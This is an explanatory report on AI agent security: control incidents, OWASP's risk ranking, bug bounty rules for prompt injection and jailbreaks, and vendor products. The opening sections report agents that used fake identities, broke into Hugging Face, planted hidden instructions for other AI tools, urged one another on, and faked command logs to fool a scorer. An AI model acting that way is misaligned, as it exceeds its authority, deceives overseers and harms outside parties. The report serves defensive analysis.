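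AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute is now restricting internet access in these tests, adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. These are mostly agent security measures. AISI can't retrain the models, which belong to Anthropic and OpenAI.

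One agent also hid instructions where it thought other companies' AI coding tools might read and obey them. For anyone running such a tool, this would have been an ordinary prompt injection, and a defence would have had to stop it whether a person or a program had written it.

### What the US government calls a control incident

In October 2026, three US agencies named such events control incidents in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the country's civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits set by their operator. Those limits may define the task or keep people in charge of it, and they may be explicit or implicit.

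An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies count prompt injections and deliberate backdoors as instructions, so an action that results from either isn't a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. The break-in at Hugging Face was both a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

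For the firm with the email assistant, the definitions would work roughly like this.

| What happens | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor downloads customer files with a stolen token | No | Yes |
| The assistant obeys a hidden instruction and sends out a file | No | Yes |
| The assistant can't find a file and breaks into a supplier's server to look for it | Yes | Yes |
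| The assistant is asked to check a large invoice and pays it | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The assistant prepares that payment, but an employee cancels it in time | A near miss | No |

Because the definition includes implicit limits, it covers the AISI case, where nobody had written down that agents mustn't deceive open-source maintainers. But somebody then has to decide afterwards what the operator had implied. That is easy when an agent uses fake identities and harder when an assistant, without being asked, copies a colleague into a reply that seems relevant to her.

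The other difficulty is deciding who counts as an adversary. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission to continue. This worked much like an indirect prompt injection, because text from a source with no authority changed what a model did. If the second agent counts as an adversary, the first was acting on an adversary's instructions. But the agencies' definition covers actions by "one or more" agents, which suggests judging the group as a whole, and nobody outside the group had told it to do anything.

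### Agent security or a fourth kind

These cases could be classed as agent security, without a new name. Agent security already covers accidents without an attacker, and a rule that blocks connections to Hugging Face works regardless of why the agent tries to connect. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA begins its technical controls with least privilege and draws throughout on existing cybersecurity practice.

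*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls the OpenAI case a containment failure, because the agents defeated controls to get more access. It calls the AISI case an authority failure, because the agents used their authorised access for purposes nobody intended. Bhushan, who designs systems that control what companies' agents may do, proposes remedies familiar from other agent security work, including short-lived credentials, permissions that narrow each time one agent passes work to another, and a check of who authorised each action.

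Those who want a fourth category can argue that this incident had a different cause. A confused deputy does harm when somebody misleads it, and an ordinary accident happens once, but OpenAI's agents kept looking for gaps for days and shared what they found. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help one another. Limiting one agent's access is a weaker safeguard if hundreds of agents can combine theirs.

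The repair is different too. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents were rewarded for cheating by searching for hidden files and probing their surroundings, and they did so increasingly often. Part of the fault was therefore in the weights, as it is with a backdoor, but nobody had tampered with them. Model security has no remedy for a model that its own developer trained badly by mistake. Fixing such a model is usually called alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend.

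The more useful answer depends on who is asking. The firm with the email assistant can't retrain the model and may never learn why it misbehaved, so for the firm this is agent security, and the response is to narrow the assistant's access. A developer has more to do, because if OpenAI had only strengthened its test systems, its model would still have been inclined to search for the next weakness in them. A fourth category is therefore useful to a developer, even though the measures that contain the model are the same.

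### OWASP's 6,639 incidents

Single cases can't show which failures are common. OWASP tried to find out for its 2026 LLM list by using 6,639 incidents, according to an article by Constantin. The incidents made up a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and practitioner consensus made up the rest.

Practitioners' views and the incident data differed most strikingly on prompt injection. Practitioners ranked it first, and it stayed first in the final list, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. The two matched closely on sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second. Misinformation was among the leading risks by number of incidents but came seventh overall.

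An invented example shows how the weights allow this. Suppose every risk gets a score out of 100 from the practitioners and another from the incidents. If prompt injection scores 100 and 10, its total is

0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5.

A risk that scored the maximum 100 for incidents would need more than 70 from practitioners to take first place. OWASP's actual scoring may differ in detail, but with weights like these, first place mostly reflects what practitioners believe.

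OWASP's explanation for the low count is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If this is right, the count is low partly because mature teams put money and work into defence, and counting only successful attacks would understate the risk.

Practitioners may instead overrate prompt injection. It is easy to demonstrate and has no complete fix, so security teams hear about it constantly, and some of the people who rank the risks also sell protection against them. The named cases give this view some support. EchoLeak, one of the best-known injections, is not known to have harmed any customer, while the theft of Drift's tokens involved no injection and may have affected over 700 organisations.

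A low count could also mean that attackers rarely tried, which weakens OWASP's argument. A public list of incidents can't be used to separate the two explanations, because it doesn't include how many injections defenders blocked or how often organisations without good defences suffered one.

Classification may also explain some of the gap. An injection that leaks customer files could be recorded in a database as a disclosure of sensitive information, because the leak is what the victim notices. Microsoft classed EchoLeak as an information disclosure vulnerability. The totals don't show how many incidents were recorded this way.

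The low count is reasonable evidence that prompt injection has caused less recorded harm than its first-place ranking suggests, but it isn't a good reason to expect the same in future. Companies have only recently begun to give agents broad access to mail, files and payments, so a successful injection can now do more damage.

### What public records leave out

Incident records rarely include the number of systems that ran without trouble. The 6,639 incidents therefore have no total to divide by, and the records can't show whether an email assistant is more likely to leak a file through an injection or a stolen token. AISI's ten runs out of 122 is a proportion, but it applies only to that unusual test.

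They also omit anything nobody noticed. AISI found its agents' behaviour through monitoring intended for other purposes and is now auditing past evaluations for similar cases it may have overlooked. Only the developer whose model is being copied can see distillation, and a backdoor that works as intended may leave only an ordinary-looking tool call as evidence.

When a company discloses an incident, it usually decides how much outsiders see. Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access: they spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could still remove any non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover its planned repairs, and they didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

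Even a complete log may not be enough to identify the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks an independent investigation should answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address that. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Without one, the public may know that an agent did something it wasn't instructed to do, but not whether the developer has fixed the cause.

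Investigators need logs to decide whether an action was instructed, and by whom, but the logs may be wrong or incomplete. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had in places made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples the investigators saw were small, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Hugging Face had good logs of what happened on its own machines but still mistook the agents' activity for an attack someone had ordered, because the evidence that nobody had ordered it was at OpenAI.

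## Who is responsible in practice: surveys, products and bug bounties

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws in their products and report them privately. A company has to decide in advance which failures it will pay for, so its rules show where it thinks its responsibility ends. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI decide mostly by the harm an attack does, and Anthropic by whether the fault lies in its own systems.

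### What four companies pay for

Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It covers flaws that depend on interaction with a language model or another generative system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. To qualify for the most serious category, an attack must change something in a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", a test quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Reporting such an attack on a flagship product like Search or Gmail earns up to $20,000, or up to $30,000 with bonuses for novelty and report quality.

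Press accounts seem to conflict on whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. Both Infosecurity Magazine and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* list prompt injections among the things Google won't pay for. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying flaws, both prompt injections. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The accounts are consistent if Google refuses injections that only change what a model writes and accepts those that cause an action or leak data.

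Microsoft grades injections by their consequences. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to click on something first. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed no click. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, typically pays nothing for injections without "a security impact on users other than the attacker", such as one that only gets Copilot to ignore its instructions in the attacker's own chat.

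OpenAI has two public bounties, one for security and one for safety. The safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers injections in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent into doing something harmful or leaking sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The bounty also covers other potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, even without an attacker, if the report shows plausible and material harm. An agent that kept attaching the wrong customer's file might qualify. Rewards go up to $7,500, and the programme also covers flaws in the connectors that link agents to other services, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

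In the May 2026 version of its public bug bounty, Anthropic limits the scope to "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code". It excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and other problems with a model's responses, and does not mention prompt injection or model theft.

| Company | Jailbreak | Injection that only changes text | Injection that causes an action or a leak | Theft of model data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
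| Google | No; users report it inside the product | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Assessed separately as a content problem | Not without a security impact on another user | Yes, as Critical or Important | Yes, up to Critical |
| OpenAI | No, except in private campaigns | Not in the category for injections | Yes, if it works at least half the time | Exposure of proprietary information |
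| Anthropic | Not in the public bounty | Apparently not | Not named | Not named |

Rules that separate text from actions work badly when a reader will act on the text. Suppose one of these companies sold the email assistant, and a researcher found an injection that made it write a false bank account number in its replies to customers. The attack only changes text, but a customer could lose a lot of money. It wouldn't fit easily into Google's top category, because it leaves the customer's account and data unchanged. It also does neither of the things that would lead Microsoft to rate an injection Critical or Important, though it plainly affects someone other than the attacker. OpenAI could accept it as a potentially harmful action.

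### Why jailbreaks have their own bounties

Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks are partly practical. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, write that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. Bounties normally reward the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks exploit the same flaw. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so Google could keep paying forever without fixing the problem.

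The last two reasons apply to prompt injection as well. A hidden instruction also has endless possible wordings, and Nasr and colleagues found new ones for nearly every defence they attacked. Only the first reason separates prompt injection from jailbreaking, because an injection can harm someone who wasn't attacking anything. The bounties' boundary is close to Willison's distinction between the two, but it depends on who is harmed, while his depends on whether an application has mixed trusted and untrusted text.

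Developers pay for jailbreaks under different rules. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of requests. The jailbreak must get past Anthropic's safety classifiers and obtain detailed answers to harmful biological questions. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to make the model answer all five of the program's biological safety questions.

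Both companies avoid the problem of endless jailbreaks by fixing the questions and paying only for techniques that work generally. OpenAI's $25,000 reward is more than three times the top reward in its safety bounty for hijacking an agent. Developers can therefore exclude jailbreaks from ordinary bounties and still consider them important, since they send them to other people and judge them by other standards. The size of a reward is a poor measure of danger, because it also depends on how hard a flaw is to find and how much a company wants outsiders to look. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since raised its top bug bounty rewards to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.

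### An attack that works one time in twenty

OpenAI's 50 per cent rule solves a problem for the staff who check reports. A conventional flaw usually works every time under the same conditions, but a model can respond differently to the same input. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who fail to reproduce a report and can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. Later changes to the model can also make a flaw disappear and come back.

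The rule fits an attacker's situation less well. Suppose a hidden instruction works on 5 per cent of the emails that contain it, independently each time. A researcher couldn't claim a reward for it under the 50 per cent rule, but an attacker who sent 20 such emails would have a chance of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

of succeeding at least once. The attacker pays almost nothing for each extra email. A company that counted only rewarded reports would miss this attack, although it might find it in its own tests, where it can run the same case many times.

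AI reports are hard to check, but they can still be useful. In the first year of Google's scheme, researchers sent more than 140 reports about generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to change something. According to Brown and Jaycox, that is similar to the rate across Google's other bounties.

### What a stolen model or a leaked prompt is worth

Microsoft rates the severity of model theft by how confidential the stolen model was. Extracting a confidential model's weights or architecture is Critical, while doing the same to a public model is Low. Its example of model theft is an attacker who makes a functionally equivalent copy using only the model's answers. If the attacker gets the weights from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft treats it as an ordinary information leak. Like OWASP and NIST, Microsoft puts thefts of the same model in different categories depending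 on the method.

The same category covers attacks on training data. Reconstructing confidential training records from a model's answers is rated Important, and confirming that a particular record was in the training data is rated Moderate. The result counts only if it is accurate or confident enough, because anyone can guess what the training data contained.

Microsoft's rules don't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, but they rate extracting another user's confidential input as Important in severity. Both attacks get a model to repeat text from its context window, but the builder wrote the system prompt and a customer wrote the confidential input. The rule on system prompts matches OWASP's advice to treat them as discoverable.

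Bounties elsewhere follow the same order. 0DIN, a bounty programme that covers several companies' models, lists $15,000 for extracting weights or architectural details, $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $100 for a system prompt. It lists $2,500 for escaping a model's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, by using the model's ability to run code or call tools.

Microsoft's bounty programme for consumer Copilot pays researchers according to how a flaw is classified. Among flaws rated Critical, an attack through the model's inputs or a theft through its answers earns at most $8,000 under the standard table. Code injection earns up to $30,000, and improper access control up to $20,000. If a report fits several types, Microsoft pays the highest amount that applies. A researcher who finds a working prompt injection therefore has a reason to show that it leads to a conventional flaw,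 which is the part of the attack that ordinary security teams already know how to fix.

These bounty schemes are poorly suited to data poisoning. In its first AI bounty rules, Google (2023) accepted attacks on training data only if a model's output then changed the state of a victim's account or data. Microsoft removed the Model Manipulation type from the Copilot reward table in September 2025 to match its severity rules, which have no heading for poisoned training data. A bounty hunter could hardly test such an attack without contaminating a model that other people use. Developers need other ways to find poisoning, such as screening data before training.

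### Flaws that companies know about but don't pay for

In *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent to a product's features and need protection against large-scale misuse. Prompt injection is hard to classify this way because it has the effects of a security vulnerability but comes from the model's ability to follow instructions, which no developer wants to remove.

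Companies can deal with this by declaring the weakness known. In November 2025, Willison (2025) noted that Google listed two kinds of attack on its coding tool Antigravity as "known issues". Prompt injections through the tool's browser agent could steal data and run code. Google was working on fixes, but researchers couldn't claim a bounty for reporting either attack. Microsoft may also refuse to pay for reports of a pattern of flaws while it looks for a broad solution. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that it would probably close reports about bypassing Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates if a fix already under way would resolve them.

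Bug bounty exclusions are sensible, since they keep a company from paying many people for the same flaw. But a deployer can't treat an exclusion as evidence that a product is safe. A flaw may be excluded because it is harmless, because another team handles it, or because it is already widely known to work.

A company can pay a bounty for a flaw without telling its customers about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes injections that the researcher Aonan Guan found in three tools for GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service. The tools read titles and comments that outsiders can write, and hidden instructions in that text made them leak credentials. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all paid Guan, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public catalogue number that security teams use to track a flaw.

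The case also shows that written rules don't fully describe what companies do. Anthropic's policy doesn't name prompt injection, yet Anthropic paid a bounty for a report of one that affected its code-review tool. An advisory would have told the tool's users to check their settings and replace any credentials the tool might have leaked, which only they could do.

### Developer, builder and deployer

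Companies assign some duties by excluding certain reports from their bug bounties. Microsoft tells people to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, even if they found them through Copilot. During an event in early 2026, Microsoft also excluded vulnerabilities in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation". Microsoft's rules thus include all three parties in the email example, because Microsoft builds products on another developer's models and lets its customers build their own agents.

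Anthropic draws a similar line for Claude Code. In one mode, the agent can change any file in its working folder without asking. Other software may later run one of those files, so an edit can have the same effect as a command. Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible for this and doesn't count it as a vulnerability. In its documentation, Anthropic also makes users responsible for reviewing the code and commands they approve.

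A rule can make users responsible for attacks they aren't able to prevent. Suppose a hidden instruction in a downloaded project gets Claude Code to alter a script that the user runs every morning. A professional programmer might reasonably accept the duty to review that edit, but someone who can't read code couldn't usefully review it. Even a programmer may turn the mode on because constant requests for approval make the agent too slow.

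Cloud companies have long published shared responsibility models, charts that divide security work between the provider and its customers. Microsoft's version for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. Microsoft handles most of the security work if a customer buys a finished assistant, and less if the customer builds one on a rented model. The customer always keeps some duties, including deciding who may use the system. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's division of duties between developers and deployers.

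Such charts work well for parts that one company controls, but less well for a hidden instruction, which the developer, the builder and the deployer can each help to stop. If each relies on the other two to stop it, the chart doesn't prevent the leak.

Companies tend to divide the work along older specialisms. A sensible division for the email assistant might look like this, though in a small firm one person may do all of it.

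| Task | Company | Team with the right skills |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model and check it for tampering | Builder | Machine learning |
| Separate outside mail from instructions | Builder | Application security |
| Issue, narrow and cancel access tokens | Deployer | Identity management |
| Watch the assistant's actions and stop it | Deployer | Security operations |

The system prompt doesn't clearly belong to any one team in this division. Product designers usually write it, because it controls the assistant's tone and tasks. But if it also contains the only rule against sending files to strangers, the designers are setting access policy, and the identity team may not know about the rule. Even a developer can't always decide in advance which team owns a problem. OpenAI, for example, lets its safety and security teams pass reports to each other "depending on scope and ownership".

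In February 2026, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, published a concept paper on the identity team's side of the problem. It proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, such as OAuth, which lets a program get limited access to someone's account without learning the password. The center's questions include how to identify an agent, how a person can give it some of their own access, and how to trace its actions afterwards. The center also asks about prompt injection, because an agent can follow an attacker's instructions even when its identity has been verified.

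The concept paper sets no requirements and mainly asks for comments and examples, but it treats an agent as needing its own identity. For the firm, that would mean giving the assistant its own account instead of letting it use an employee's login. The firm could then narrow or cancel the assistant's access separately, and its records would show whether the employee or the assistant had opened a file.

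### What surveys can show about ownership and incidents

Surveys might show whether companies divide the work like this, but most come from businesses that sell the protection the surveys find missing. One of the better-documented examples is IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches. The research firm Ponemon Institute did the study, and IBM sponsored and published it. Of the 600 organisations covered, 13 per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97 per cent said they had lacked proper access controls for AI.

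All 600 organisations had suffered some kind of data breach in the year or so before, because that is how the researchers chose them. The 13 per cent is therefore a share of organisations with breaches, and the share among all organisations could be much lower. The second figure is also based on a small group:

600 × 0.13 = 78 organisations.

The 97 per cent figure suggests that missing access controls caused the breaches, but establishing that would require a comparison with organisations whose AI systems were safe. If 97 per cent of those organisations also lacked the controls, the figure would be no help to a firm deciding what to buy. IBM sells software for managing access, so it benefits if readers conclude that missing controls were the cause. The survey answers may still be true, but IBM's interest is a good reason to ask for the comparison.

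The wording of survey questions also affects the results. "A breach of an AI model or application" could mean stolen weights, a successful injection or a stolen token, so the answers can't be used to compare the three kinds of security. A question about "confirmed or suspected" incidents would produce a higher figure than one about confirmed incidents alone, and a manager who hears only the headline figure can't tell which question the researchers asked. Answers about ownership can also mislead. A security chief and a machine learning engineer at the same company may each say that their own team is responsible for agents, and a survey that reaches only one of them will record a clear owner and miss the disagreement.

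OWASP's ranking has a related problem because it rests mostly on practitioners' views. Practitioners know what worries them and what they spend time on, but they have no special knowledge of undetected attacks, and polling them can't replace counting attacks.

### What vendors mean by the three terms

Security vendors also disagree about what model security covers. CloudSEK counts prompt injection as a threat to AI models, and Airia places prompt scanners in a "model era" that came before agents. Microsoft puts prompt injection in a category of attacks that change a model's responses "without modifying the model itself". If a customer asked for model security, one vendor could supply a scanner that looks for backdoors in weights, and another could supply a filter for incoming text. Comparing their prices would be pointless because the products do different jobs.

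Each vendor uses the terms in a way that suits its product. A company that sells filters can offer more if "model security" includes prompts, and one that sells controls for agents has a reason to describe filters as outdated. OWASP's rule separates models used as components from models that act, so a customer can at least ask which kind the protected system uses.

Large security companies have bought many of the specialists. Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence, which tested models and filtered their inputs and outputs. Cisco then used the company's technology in a product called AI Defense. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, SentinelOne agreed to buy a firm named Prompt Security, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, which was known for detecting prompt injections. That year Palo Alto Networks also launched Prisma AIRS, a single product that scans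 models, tests applications with simulated attacks, filters traffic while they run and secures agents.

These purchases could mean that the division was partly marketing. Small companies needed a category they could claim to lead, and the categories mattered less once a bigger company owned several of them. The contradictory definitions support this reading, as does the product range of the firm Prompt Security, which covered employees' use of AI tools and agents as well as prompts.

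The contents of the combined products support another reading, that vendors are bundling separate disciplines. A model scanner needs the weights and runs before anyone installs the model. A filter reads each input while the application runs, and an access control requires information about which accounts the agent uses. Combining the three doesn't let the filter find a backdoor in the weights or the scanner revoke a token. Security companies have long bundled email filters with antivirus software for the same commercial reasons, even though the two do different work.

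The second reading explains the products better, although the first accounts for their names. A combined product can still help investigators trace the cause of an incident, which separate tools make harder. If the firm's assistant sends a file to a stranger, an investigator with all the records in one place can see which email came in, which tool call followed and which token opened the file. That would make it easier to tell a hidden instruction from a stolen token, though not necessarily from a backdoor.

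Buying from one vendor can also make the layers less independent. If the same detection model checks both the incoming email and the resulting tool call, an attacker who learns to evade it may get past both layers. The firm would learn more by asking how each part makes its decision than by counting the kinds of security the product includes. It would still need someone on its identity team to limit what the assistant's token can access, because the vendor doesn't know which customer files the assistant needs.
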